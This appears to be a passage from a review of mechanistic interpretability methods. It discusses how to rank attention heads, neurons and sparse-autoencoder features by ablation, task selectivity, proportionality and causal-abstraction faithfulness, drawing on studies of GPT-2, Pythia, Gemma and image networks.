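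Bali and colleagues also found that the vectors to which every layer adds its output were more similar across models than individual heads were, although they used a different measure of similarity for the vectors. In later layers, ablating less stable heads tended to do more harm, but the correlations were small and noisy. If this pattern holds more widely, some of the heads that matter most in one model will be the hardest to find in another. Similar attention weights also don't guarantee similar effects, because two heads can attend to the same token and pass on different information.

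### Changes during training and with model size

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers who find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 usually don't know whether it exists in the next size up, in another training run or at an earlier stage of training. According to Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, "the same circuit" could mean that components in two models do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, interact with similar components, or have a similar geometry.

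Trott tested two of these possibilities on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. Their location was less predictable, and in the smallest size they formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. A ranking of heads by layer and number would therefore not apply to another run, though a description of what the leading heads attend to might.

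The components behind a behaviour can also change within a single training run after the behaviour has settled. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model reached a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ended at 91.7%. In all ten runs, and in a one-billion-parameter model, the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

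In the larger model, heads 15.7 and 15.2 at first carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was plural. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. The neurons that process the subject changed less, and 18 of the 21 in the circuit at step 18,000 were still there at the end. Neurons that had sent their information through head 15.7 increasingly sent it through 13.7. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which found that a circuit's algorithm can stay the same through training while its components change.

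Separately trained copies of larger models may end up more alike, at least in what they predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of separately trained models first became more similar, then diverged and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. Bali and colleagues, by contrast, found that heads in the middle of deeper models were harder to match, but their largest model had only 124 million parameters. Neither result shows how well heads would match across separately trained models with billions of parameters.

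## Ablation with matched controls: whether a head's effect is confined to one task

A head can rank highly across many samples of text just because ablating it disrupts whatever the model is doing. To test whether the head matters to one task in particular, a researcher has to compare it with other heads and also ablate it during another task. Juli Huang did both for the smallest GPT-2 in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026).

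### Copying words

Each prompt in Huang's main task contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "river chair apple stone. river chair apple". The right continuation is "stone". Huang generated 200 of these prompts and, before measuring any effects, split them evenly into a discovery set, used only to choose heads, and a held-out set, used only to test them. Without this split, a head could get credit for a lucky result on the prompts used to select it.

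Huang set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A fall of 0.412 nats, for example, multiplies the word's probability by e^−0.412, or about 0.66.

The five heads with the largest effects in the discovery set became the candidates. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Another 1,000 sets were layer-matched, with three other heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. Layer-matching matters because all the later layers build on the first, so ablating almost any head there might do more harm than usual. The results on the held-out prompts were:

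| Heads | Average effect on copying (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Ablating any of the control sets did less harm than ablating the candidates. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data (Spearman correlation 0.974, where 1 means identical rankings). Because both halves use the same template, this shows that the estimates are stable but doesn't test whether the heads have the same effect on other kinds of text.

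Each effect in the table is an average over five heads, which Huang ablated one at a time. The ranking could therefore have missed heads that back each other up, as nearly happened with GPT-2's name movers.

### The same heads on arithmetic

To test for task selectivity, Huang ablated the heads again on 200 additions such as "Q: 7+12=" and calculated

selectivity = effect on copying − effect on arithmetic.

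Ablating the candidates reduced performance on arithmetic by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds as much as on copying, which gave them a selectivity of 0.139 nats. Random sets averaged 0.011, but the middle 90% of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, and about 8% scored at least as high as the candidates. Huang had also committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the candidates' selectivity fell to 0.056, and 27% of random sets scored at least as high.

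The ranking is therefore reproducible, but there is no good evidence that the top heads are selective for copying. The result was different in DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, where the same procedure gave the top five heads an average effect of 0.586 nats on copying and a selectivity of 0.492, which no random set matched. Huang orders causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodable information, the effect of an intervention, a task-specific contribution, and a mechanistic role. The GPT-2 heads reach the third level, the effect of an intervention.

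But arithmetic is a questionable control, because GPT-2 got none of the additions right. It typically gave the correct sum a probability of about 0.0006, which a loss of 0.273 nats reduces to 0.00045. On copying, ablating one of the candidates typically reduces the right word's probability from about 0.44 to 0.29. The harm is almost entirely to copying when measured in probabilities, but not when measured in log-probabilities. GPT-2 also has no working method of addition for an ablation to damage, so the loss on arithmetic may reflect something more general, such as how likely the model is to output any number after an equals sign. A second task that the model does well would be a better control.

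Subtracting one effect from the other also mixes the size of an effect with how selective it is. If ablating a head raises the loss by 0.50 nats on copying and 0.30 on arithmetic, the head scores 0.20. A head whose ablation raises the loss by 0.15 nats on copying and not at all on arithmetic scores only 0.15, although it is more selective.

### Floors, ceilings and misplaced zeros

Accuracy would have been a worse measure than log-probability. GPT-2's accuracy was 0% on arithmetic and 99.5% on copying. Since accuracy can't fall below 0%, ablating a head would never appear to harm arithmetic, and a researcher might conclude that every head whose ablation harms copying is perfectly selective. Accuracy could also miss harm to copying, because ablation could reduce the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the model's answer.

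Huang also found a mistake in an existing ablation program. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer outputs 64 numbers per token. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, so each of the 768 resulting numbers can contain contributions from all 12 heads. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head. The program set 64 numbers to zero after it, which removes part of every head's contribution. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two methods' top-five lists had no heads in common. In Woodward's terms, the program intervened on a different variable from the one the researcher had named.

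Even if an experimenter zeroes a head's output in the right place, zero may lie outside the output's normal range. Craver and colleagues require the values that an experimenter imposes on a part to overlap with the values it takes during the behaviour. In their example, brushing a worm's head makes a touch-sensitive neuron fire faster, but no amount of brushing will kill the neuron. Overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but its death does not show how the worm responds to touch. Huang acknowledges that zero ablation might cause similar problems and did not test other replacements.

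Controls from the same layer can also change how we interpret a plausible result. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads in a very small language model, Pythia-14M, that attended more to the words around an ambiguous word as the model got better at distinguishing its senses. Ablating these heads reduced performance, but by the end of training the effect was indistinguishable from that of ablating heads in the same layer whose attention had not changed this way.

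### Task selectivity and one-to-one specificity

Under Woodward's one-to-one specificity, the cause should have no other effect and the effect no other cause, as Blanchard notes in *Specificity of association in epidemiology* (2022). Task selectivity concerns only the first condition. If each of five heads affects copying and nothing else, all five are perfectly task-selective, but none is the only cause of copying.

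Unlike one-to-one specificity, which depends on the number of effects a head has, task selectivity takes their size into account. If ablating a head raises the loss by 2 nats on copying and 0.01 on arithmetic, the head has two effects but is highly selective for copying. Nearly every head has some small effect on nearly every task, so counting effects would make almost all heads look unspecific.

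Blanchard argues that epidemiologists also consider how different the effects are, which Woodward's account leaves out. In 1965 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill treated the link between nickel refining and cancer as highly specific, although refiners had high rates of both lung and nose cancer. He contrasted it with unpasteurised milk, which can cause illnesses as varied as scarlet fever, tuberculosis and dysentery. By this standard, a head that helps to copy both names and ordinary words is more specific than one that helps with copying and arithmetic, though each serves two tasks. A selectivity score therefore depends on the control task. For a head that copies words, copying names would be a harder test than arithmetic. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, calls the idea of one cause with one effect "quite vague". One reason to agree is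 that we have to decide what counts as a separate effect.

Control tasks also resemble what epidemiologists call negative controls. Women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease, but they also had a lower risk of violent death, which hormones could hardly prevent. Social and economic status probably explains both. In an ablation experiment, the researcher sets the head's output, so a hidden common cause like this can't explain a drop in arithmetic performance. The ablation caused the drop, which is evidence against describing the head as one that only copies.

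### Selective units in image networks

Researchers had a similar argument about image networks in 2018, although "selective" there described what a unit responds to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit (a neuron or a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) a score for class selectivity:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

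Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the image class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the harm from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. The results were similar when they replaced class selectivity with the mutual information between a unit's activation and the class. A unit's activation can therefore carry a lot of information about the class even if the network loses little without that unit.

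Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much ablating it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest fall in any one class quite well. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

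The two teams' results are compatible because the teams measured relevance to different things. Ranking heads by the average harm from ablating them across many tasks could likewise miss a head that is essential to one task.

Ablating a trained network can't show whether it had to develop selective units, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, so Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes makes them perform worse. This doesn't conflict with the result for beds, since a network can rely on a unit that a differently trained network wouldn't need.

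### What a neuron carries and what it causes

Language models show the same gap between information and effect. In Kadir and colleagues' experiment with website records, ranking neurons by observed information and by ablation gave the same top neuron in only one of five models. In three others, the two top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

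The neuron wasn't a reliable signal even in the model where the rankings agreed. Kadir and colleagues tested that model's single-neuron classifier on 500 internet records from another source and 500 trivia questions. The classifier had been perfect on the original prompts, but on this new set it scored 0.535, barely better than guessing. A classifier using the selected heads' full outputs still scored 1. In three of the other models, the single-neuron classifier did worse than guessing.

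Kadir and colleagues also measured the task selectivity of whole heads. They took the effect of ablating a head on retrieving a name or address, and subtracted the average effect on three control questions. One control asked for the website's category and another asked what "IP" stands for, both with the record still in the prompt. The third was an arithmetic question without a record. The first two match the main task more closely than the arithmetic question does, because they change what the model has to do while keeping most of the text the same.

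Kadir and colleagues chose 20 heads per model that had positive selectivity and did well in patching tests. They trained a classifier on these heads' outputs to detect when a model was retrieving a name or address from a record. The classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts, but when they asked a model for a website's address without supplying any record, it gave a false positive every time, in all five models. Removing heads that responded to network vocabulary eliminated all of these errors in the three Qwen models but none in the two Gemma models.

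A head can therefore have selective effects even when its output also reflects the wording of the question. The result may be partly due to the classifier, because its training examples did not include address questions without a record.

### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether similarity to the human brain identifies the attention heads that a model depends on. In an earlier experiment, electrodes recorded people's brain activity while they looked at seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns used, the researchers calculated how much the average signals from the front of people's heads differed. They did the same for the outputs of every attention head in 17 language models doing a text version of the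 task. An attention head's brain score is the correlation between its 28 differences and the human ones.

They also gave each head a patching score, which is how much the probability of the right answer rises when the head's average output on intact prompts replaces its output on a prompt with a scrambled pattern. The correlation between brain and patching scores averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077.

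A third score, the concept score, measured how well a head's output reflected the abstract pattern regardless of whether the prompt used English words, German words or symbols. Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in the order of each score and compared the fall in accuracy with that from removing equally many random heads:

| Order of removal | Largest extra fall in accuracy (points) | Share of heads removed by then |
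|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Removing heads by brain score still did more harm than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so similarity to the brain is a weak but not useless guide to which heads matter. The study used only one kind of brain signal and eight patterns, and another signal might pick out different heads.

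Some heads attended mostly to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is where people tended to look too. Removing these "novelty" heads did less harm than removing random ones, with accuracy about 14 points higher when 30% of heads were gone. One possible reason is that novelty heads are common in layers where ablation does little damage. Another might be that other heads compensated for the missing ones. Pinier and colleagues did not use layer-matched controls like Huang's, which they acknowledge would help separate the effect of a head's type from that of its location.

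Other heads attended mainly to repeated items. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 130 of these heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. After the removal, a classifier could still identify the pattern with 100% accuracy from the outputs of later heads with high concept scores. Measuring only the information in those later heads would have missed the effect of the removal.

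## Heads, neurons or features: which unit should be ranked

Huang ranked whole attention heads, while Kadir and colleagues ranked the individual numbers in heads' outputs. A researcher has to choose which kind of unit to rank before scoring any, and proportionality is one way to judge that choice.

### A head with two signals

Suppose a head outputs four numbers, each 0 or 1. The first two encode which of four names the model will produce next. The other two encode which of four languages the text is in, which affects later words. All 16 combinations are equally likely. If we call each number a neuron, as Kadir and colleagues do, and want to explain only which name the model produces, the possible units score as follows:

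| Unit | Mutual information with the name (bits) | Surplus detail (bits) | Ratio of mutual information to joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both name neurons together | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One name neuron | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One language neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The whole head gets the same ratio as the single name neuron, but the head is too coarse a unit because it includes a signal that doesn't affect the name, while the neuron is too fine because it carries only half of the signal that does. Ablating the whole head would also disrupt the language, so the head would seem unselective even though its two name neurons affect only the name.

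In a real network, the name signal might be spread across hundreds of neurons. Researchers can't tell from the network's design which unit is the right one to rank, so they have to look for it.

### Contributions spread across heads

Heads would still be good units if each did a distinct job. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, investigated this in an image classifier, using a method they call CODEC. A neuron's contribution is the amount it adds to a chosen output, here the score of the class that the network rates most likely. In its simplest form, it is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes:

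contribution of neuron j = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ.

Suppose the output for a class is y = 2h₁ − h₂ and the activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4. The contributions are 6 and −4, which add up to the output of 2. The second neuron is more active, but it lowers the output. In a real network the gradient varies, so Melander and colleagues move from a baseline to the image in ten steps and combine the gradients from all of them. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find "modes", which are groups of neurons that tend to contribute together.

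Contributions are computed from gradients, so they only estimate what an intervention would do. The researchers therefore also checked them by ablation. In one network, they removed the 2% of channels weighted most heavily by the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders. Accuracy fell sharply for black widows and hardly changed for other classes.

To study heads, they used ViT-B, a transformer for images with 12 heads in each layer. For each image, they added up the contributions within each head and measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed. Their measure was the Hoyer index,

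sparsity = (√n − Σ|c| / √Σc²) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of heads and c is a head's total. The index is 0 if all the heads contribute equally, 1 if a single head does everything, and 0.41 if six of the 12 share the work equally. For comparison, the researchers sorted the same output dimensions into 12 random groups and calculated the index again.

Contributions were only slightly more concentrated in the learned heads than in the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. Individual dimensions were much more uneven, with an index sometimes above 0.5. Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are minimally specialised, because the dimensions that matter are scattered across them.

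This is a reason to doubt that heads are the right unit for that network, but the index measures concentration rather than division of labour. It would be 0 even if each head supplied a different kind of information, as long as all 12 counted equally for every image. The result also may not apply to language models, since a few heads in GPT-2's name circuit had much larger effects than the rest.

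### Swapping the value of a variable

A researcher who has a hypothesis about what a part of a network represents can test it more directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of such tests. Researchers compare the network with a simple algorithm whose variables people can understand. An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and which activations correspond to each of the variable's values.

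The test, an interchange intervention, compares the result of activation patching with the algorithm's prediction. The researcher patches one part's activations from a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues work through an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one matches. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it answers "true" if the two are equal. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons correspond to the first variable and four others to the second.

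Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the first pair matches in the base and only the second pair matches in the source, so the answer to each is "false". If the second variable takes its value from the source, the algorithm has two matches and its answer changes to "true". Copying the activations of the four corresponding neurons from the source also changes the network's answer to "true", although the network answers "false" to either input on its own.

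One successful swap is weak evidence, however. If the researcher had copied the other four neurons by mistake, neither pair would have matched, and the network would still have answered "true". The source pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle would expose the mistake, because its first pair matches, as in the base, and copying the wrong neurons would leave the answer at "false". With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and the hand-built network gives the same answer as the algorithm on every swap.

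### Degrees of faithfulness

Trained networks seldom agree with a simple algorithm every time, so Geiger and colleagues define faithfulness as a matter of degree:

faithfulness = S[ Sim(network after swap i, algorithm after swap i) ], with i drawn from P.

The researcher has to choose Sim, a measure of how similar two results are; P, a probability distribution over swaps; and S, a statistic that summarises the similarity scores. The most common version, interchange intervention accuracy, scores agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 and takes the average. Someone doing safety work might prefer the worst case to the average. If the algorithm correctly predicts the results of 95% of swaps, its faithfulness is 0.95 on average and 0 in the worst case.

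Low accuracies are also easy to misread. In the shapes example, if all inputs were equally likely, swapping neurons that have no effect would still match the algorithm's predictions for the second variable on 5/9 of swaps, or about 56%, because that is how often two random inputs have the same value for that variable.

Geiger and colleagues connect their theory to proportionality through an operation called value merge, which combines several values of a variable into one, much as "red" covers every shade that makes the pigeon peck. In the shapes network, it reduces the many possible activations of four neurons to "match" and "no match". If a merge combines activations that lead to different outputs, the resulting variable has too little detail, so some predictions will be wrong and accuracy will fall.

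It doesn't penalise surplus detail. In the head with two signals, suppose the algorithm predicts that the model will produce the name the swapped unit encoded in the source text. Swapping the whole head or both name neurons confirms this prediction every time. Swapping one name neuron confirms it half of the time, and swapping a language neuron a quarter of the time. The head and the pair of name neurons therefore tie at 100%, as they would under Woodward's revised account of proportionality, although the pair's ratio in the table is twice the head's.

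Accuracy also doesn't measure how fine-grained a unit's influence is, since a unit that acts like a two-valued switch and one that acts like a dial with a thousand settings can both score 100%. It also depends on the researcher's hypothesis about what the unit does, so an important head can score low if that hypothesis is wrong.

The theory allows a unit to be spread across several neurons. A researcher can rotate activation space, swap values along one of the new axes and rotate back. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of building one by hand, they could learn a rotation that made the algorithm fit the network. They treat any proposed set of units as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

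### Features from a sparse dictionary

Learning such a rotation requires a hypothesis about which variable to look for. Sparse autoencoders propose units without one. They rebuild a layer's activations, x, as a sum of directions weighted by feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The researcher chooses its size in advance.

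In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size yields a definitive list of features. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of the smallest GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest dictionary usually made its reconstructions more accurate, so it had been missing information.

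Some features in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting, and others combine several features, so a larger dictionary isn't simply more complete. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others.

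The penalty encourages such combinations. If pictures show three shapes in three colours, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square needs to activate only "blue square".

The size of the feature dictionary can change a ranking even though the network is the same. Suppose a small dictionary has one "blue" feature, which a larger dictionary splits into three, one for each shape. The model names the colour, all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, and ablating a feature makes the model fail whenever that feature is active. Ablating "blue" lowers accuracy by 3/9, or 0.33, while ablating "blue square" lowers it by 1/9, or 0.11. An unrelated feature with an effect of 0.20 would rank below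 "blue" in the small dictionary but above all three blue features in the large one.

Feature absorption causes a less obvious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead, and ablating it affected the model's answer on that word far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of the "short" feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

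Absorption happens because every instance of "short" starts with S. If the feature for "short" includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the autoencoder can rebuild the same activations with one active feature instead of two, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. It remains a concern in newer designs. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains an autoencoder to learn a hierarchy of features, measures absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests.

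Absorption is worse than splitting for a ranking by stability. The "starts with S" feature looks unstable because the dictionary makes its effect disappear on certain words, even though the network may use the same direction for all of them.

Splitting may not be a defect. Williams and colleagues point out that it is a problem only if a network has one true decomposition, which philosophers of science would not take for granted. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as the correct one. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The choice of unit then depends on a purpose, as the level of detail did in Kinney and Lombrozo's pharmacy example.

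### Heads, neurons and features compared

Researchers turned to learned features partly because circuits made of neurons seemed to need too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this apparent excess to where earlier studies measured. A layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix. Earlier comparisons used the results of that multiplication, each of which mixes contributions from the whole layer. The faulty ablation program that Huang found had a similar error in how it handled heads.

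Using the activations before the multiplication made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect as well, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of learned features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness.

Li and Subramani compared all three kinds of unit in Gemma 2 2B on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. They took the top tenth of the units for each example and defined a task's circuit as the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They measured task selectivity by how much more performance on a task fell when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's. The table gives averages over the six tasks, except in the first row, which gives a range.

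| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra harm to the circuit's own task (% of normal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole layers of neurons | 91–100% | −0.2 |
| Single neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| Learned features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

As in the other models in the study, the large units recurred far more often than neurons, but only neurons and features were selective for a task. Quadrupling the dictionary size made little difference to how often features recurred on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

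The top row is weak evidence about heads, though, because whole layers of neurons made up more than 90% of its circuits in the Gemma models under the attribution method used for these figures. The feature circuits were also about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits (226 units against 2,242), but this is partly a result of the counting rule. Li and Subramani took a tenth of all the neurons, about 24,000 per example, but a tenth of only those features that differed between the two inputs of a patching pair, about 1,100 to 3,100.

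On the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the top tenth of features for each example separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

One would expect this if a head can take many values and a dictionary splits them into separate on-off features. Suppose a head carries one of four equally likely names, and a dictionary has one on-off feature for each name. The head has 2 bits of mutual information with the name, and each feature has 0.81. With 1,000 names, the head's score rises to about 10 bits and each feature's falls to about 0.01, although the features together carry the same signal as the head. The head would also affect every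 text, while each feature would affect one text in a thousand. The head's higher scores for fine-grained influence and stability would therefore come entirely from the choice of unit.

### A common effect and a common distribution

Scores for units of different sizes can be compared only if the researcher uses the same effect and the same distribution for all of them. In the head with two signals, for example, the two name neurons had a ratio of 1 and the whole head had a ratio of 0.5 when the effect was the name alone. If the effect also includes the language the model continues in, the head determines all 4 bits and its ratio rises to 1, while the name neurons determine only 2 of the 4 bits and their ratio drops to 0.5.

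Changing the distribution of texts can also change the ranking. If the effect is the name alone but every text is in English, the language signal never varies, so the head has no surplus detail and ties with the name neurons at 1.

The common effect might be the model's probabilities for the next token on a fixed set of texts, and the replacement values for every unit might come from the same 1,000 source texts. Setting features to zero while giving heads their average output would break the rule that all units are tested under the same conditions. Testing each feature only on texts where it is active would also break it, because a feature needed once in a thousand texts would then look as important as one needed in every text. Even under the same conditions, the scores of a head and its neurons overlap, so adding them would count the same influence twice.

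Features have a further disadvantage, because an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the remainder that the features missed ranged from 6% of the variance in the first layer to 53% in a late one. Patching a whole layer's activations also changes this remainder, but its effect isn't attributed to any feature. Arora and colleagues treat the remainder as a separate unit that a circuit can include, and a ranking of features could do the same.

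## From a ranking to a boundary: what graded measures can replace

Different measures can rank the heads differently, even when a researcher tests every head under the same conditions. Suppose head A scores 1.8 bits for specificity on half of all texts and has no effect on the rest, while head B scores 1.0 bit but has an effect on 95% of texts. A then ranks higher for specificity and B for stability.

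A researcher can get a single order by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, so B comes first. But squaring the bits before multiplying gives 1.62 for A and 0.95 for B, so A comes first. If the researcher adds the numbers instead, the order depends on the unit. A comes first in bits, with a total of 2.30 to B's 1.95, but B comes first in bytes (eight bits each), with about 1.08 to A's 0.73.

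The plain product has a natural meaning, since 0.90 bits is A's average score over all texts, but an average doesn't measure stability.

### Three measures and no winner

Proportionality can add a third ranking. In the invented example below, the researcher describes every head's outputs by the same rule, because the heads can't otherwise be compared on proportionality.

| Head | Specificity (bits) | Stability (share of texts) | Proportionality |
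|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 50% | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 95% | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 80% | 0.9 |

A does better than B on specificity and proportionality, B does better than C on specificity and stability, and C does better than A on proportionality and stability. Ranking the heads by a majority of the measures would therefore put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that anyone who wants an overall degree of causation faces this problem. They borrow a theorem about combining voters' preferences, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. For causes, the requirements are:

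- The method works for any pattern of rankings on the separate measures.
- If one cause ranks above another on every measure, it ranks above it overall.
- The order of two causes doesn't depend on how either compares with some other cause.
- No single measure always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four requirements and still produce a complete ranking of three or more candidates.

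The theorem covers methods that use only the order of the candidates on each measure. Multiplying the measures uses their numerical values, so it can meet all four requirements and still rank every head. But someone has to decide how much specificity a gain in stability is worth. Squaring the number of bits of specificity gives specificity twice the weight, and nothing in the network determines whether that weighting is right.

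### Leaving some pairs unranked

The alternative is a partial order, in which one head outranks another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. None of the three heads in the table outranks another. If a head D scored 0.9 bits, 90% and 0.3, B would outrank it, but A and C would not.

A partial order doesn't depend on units or weights. It also avoids counting one property twice, which a sum would do if it included measures of both proportionality and one-to-one specificity.

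The drawback is that many pairs remain unranked. If the three measures were unrelated, only a quarter of all pairs would be ranked, or about 2,574 of the 10,296 pairs of heads in the smallest GPT-2. On average, 16 of its 144 heads would have no head above them. More pairs would be ranked if the measures were positively correlated. Oftedal objects that the three properties can conflict with effect size. Adding effect size as a fourth measure would answer this objection but leave even more pairs unranked. The researcher should also ignore differences smaller than the measurement error, because otherwise a meaningless gap of 0.001 bits could stop one head from outranking another.

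Baron and colleagues accept that an incomplete order could avoid Arrow's result. They reject it as a way to measure degrees of causation because courts and moral judges need to compare everyone who shares responsibility for a harm. Explaining a network doesn't require dividing blame, so an incomplete order is less of a problem there. A researcher can still use it to identify heads that are worse than some other head in every respect. If there is time to study only five heads, the researcher may have to choose among the rest by deciding which property matters most for the question.

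### Testing a ranking at many sizes

Even a complete ranking doesn't determine where a circuit ends. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, wanted to compare methods without letting the choice of cut-off affect the result. They therefore test each ranking at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a network's connections to all of them. At each size they keep the chosen connections and patch the others with values from a contrasting input. They then calculate

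faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)].

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the contrasting input. The empty circuit is the model with everything patched. If m is 3 for the whole model, −3 for the empty circuit and 1.5 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and calculate two scores from the curve. The performance score is the area under the curve, and it is higher for rankings that put helpful components near the top. The distance score is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the model, so this score is more suitable for someone who also wants to explain components that oppose the right answer.

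The table shows some results for the name task. The last column is for a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Each number in that column is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it.

| Method of ranking connections | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
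| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Fast approximation that changes the input in small steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

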